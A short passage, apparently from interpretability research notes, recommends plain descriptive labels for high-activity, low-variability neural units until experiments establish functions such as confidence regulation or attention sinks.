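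For screening, a plain description such as "units with high average activity and low CV on these prompts" is safer than "infrastructure" because it doesn't imply a known function. If later experiments show that some of these units regulate confidence or help create attention sinks, researchers can rename those units accordingly and keep the plain description for the rest, whose function would still be unknown.
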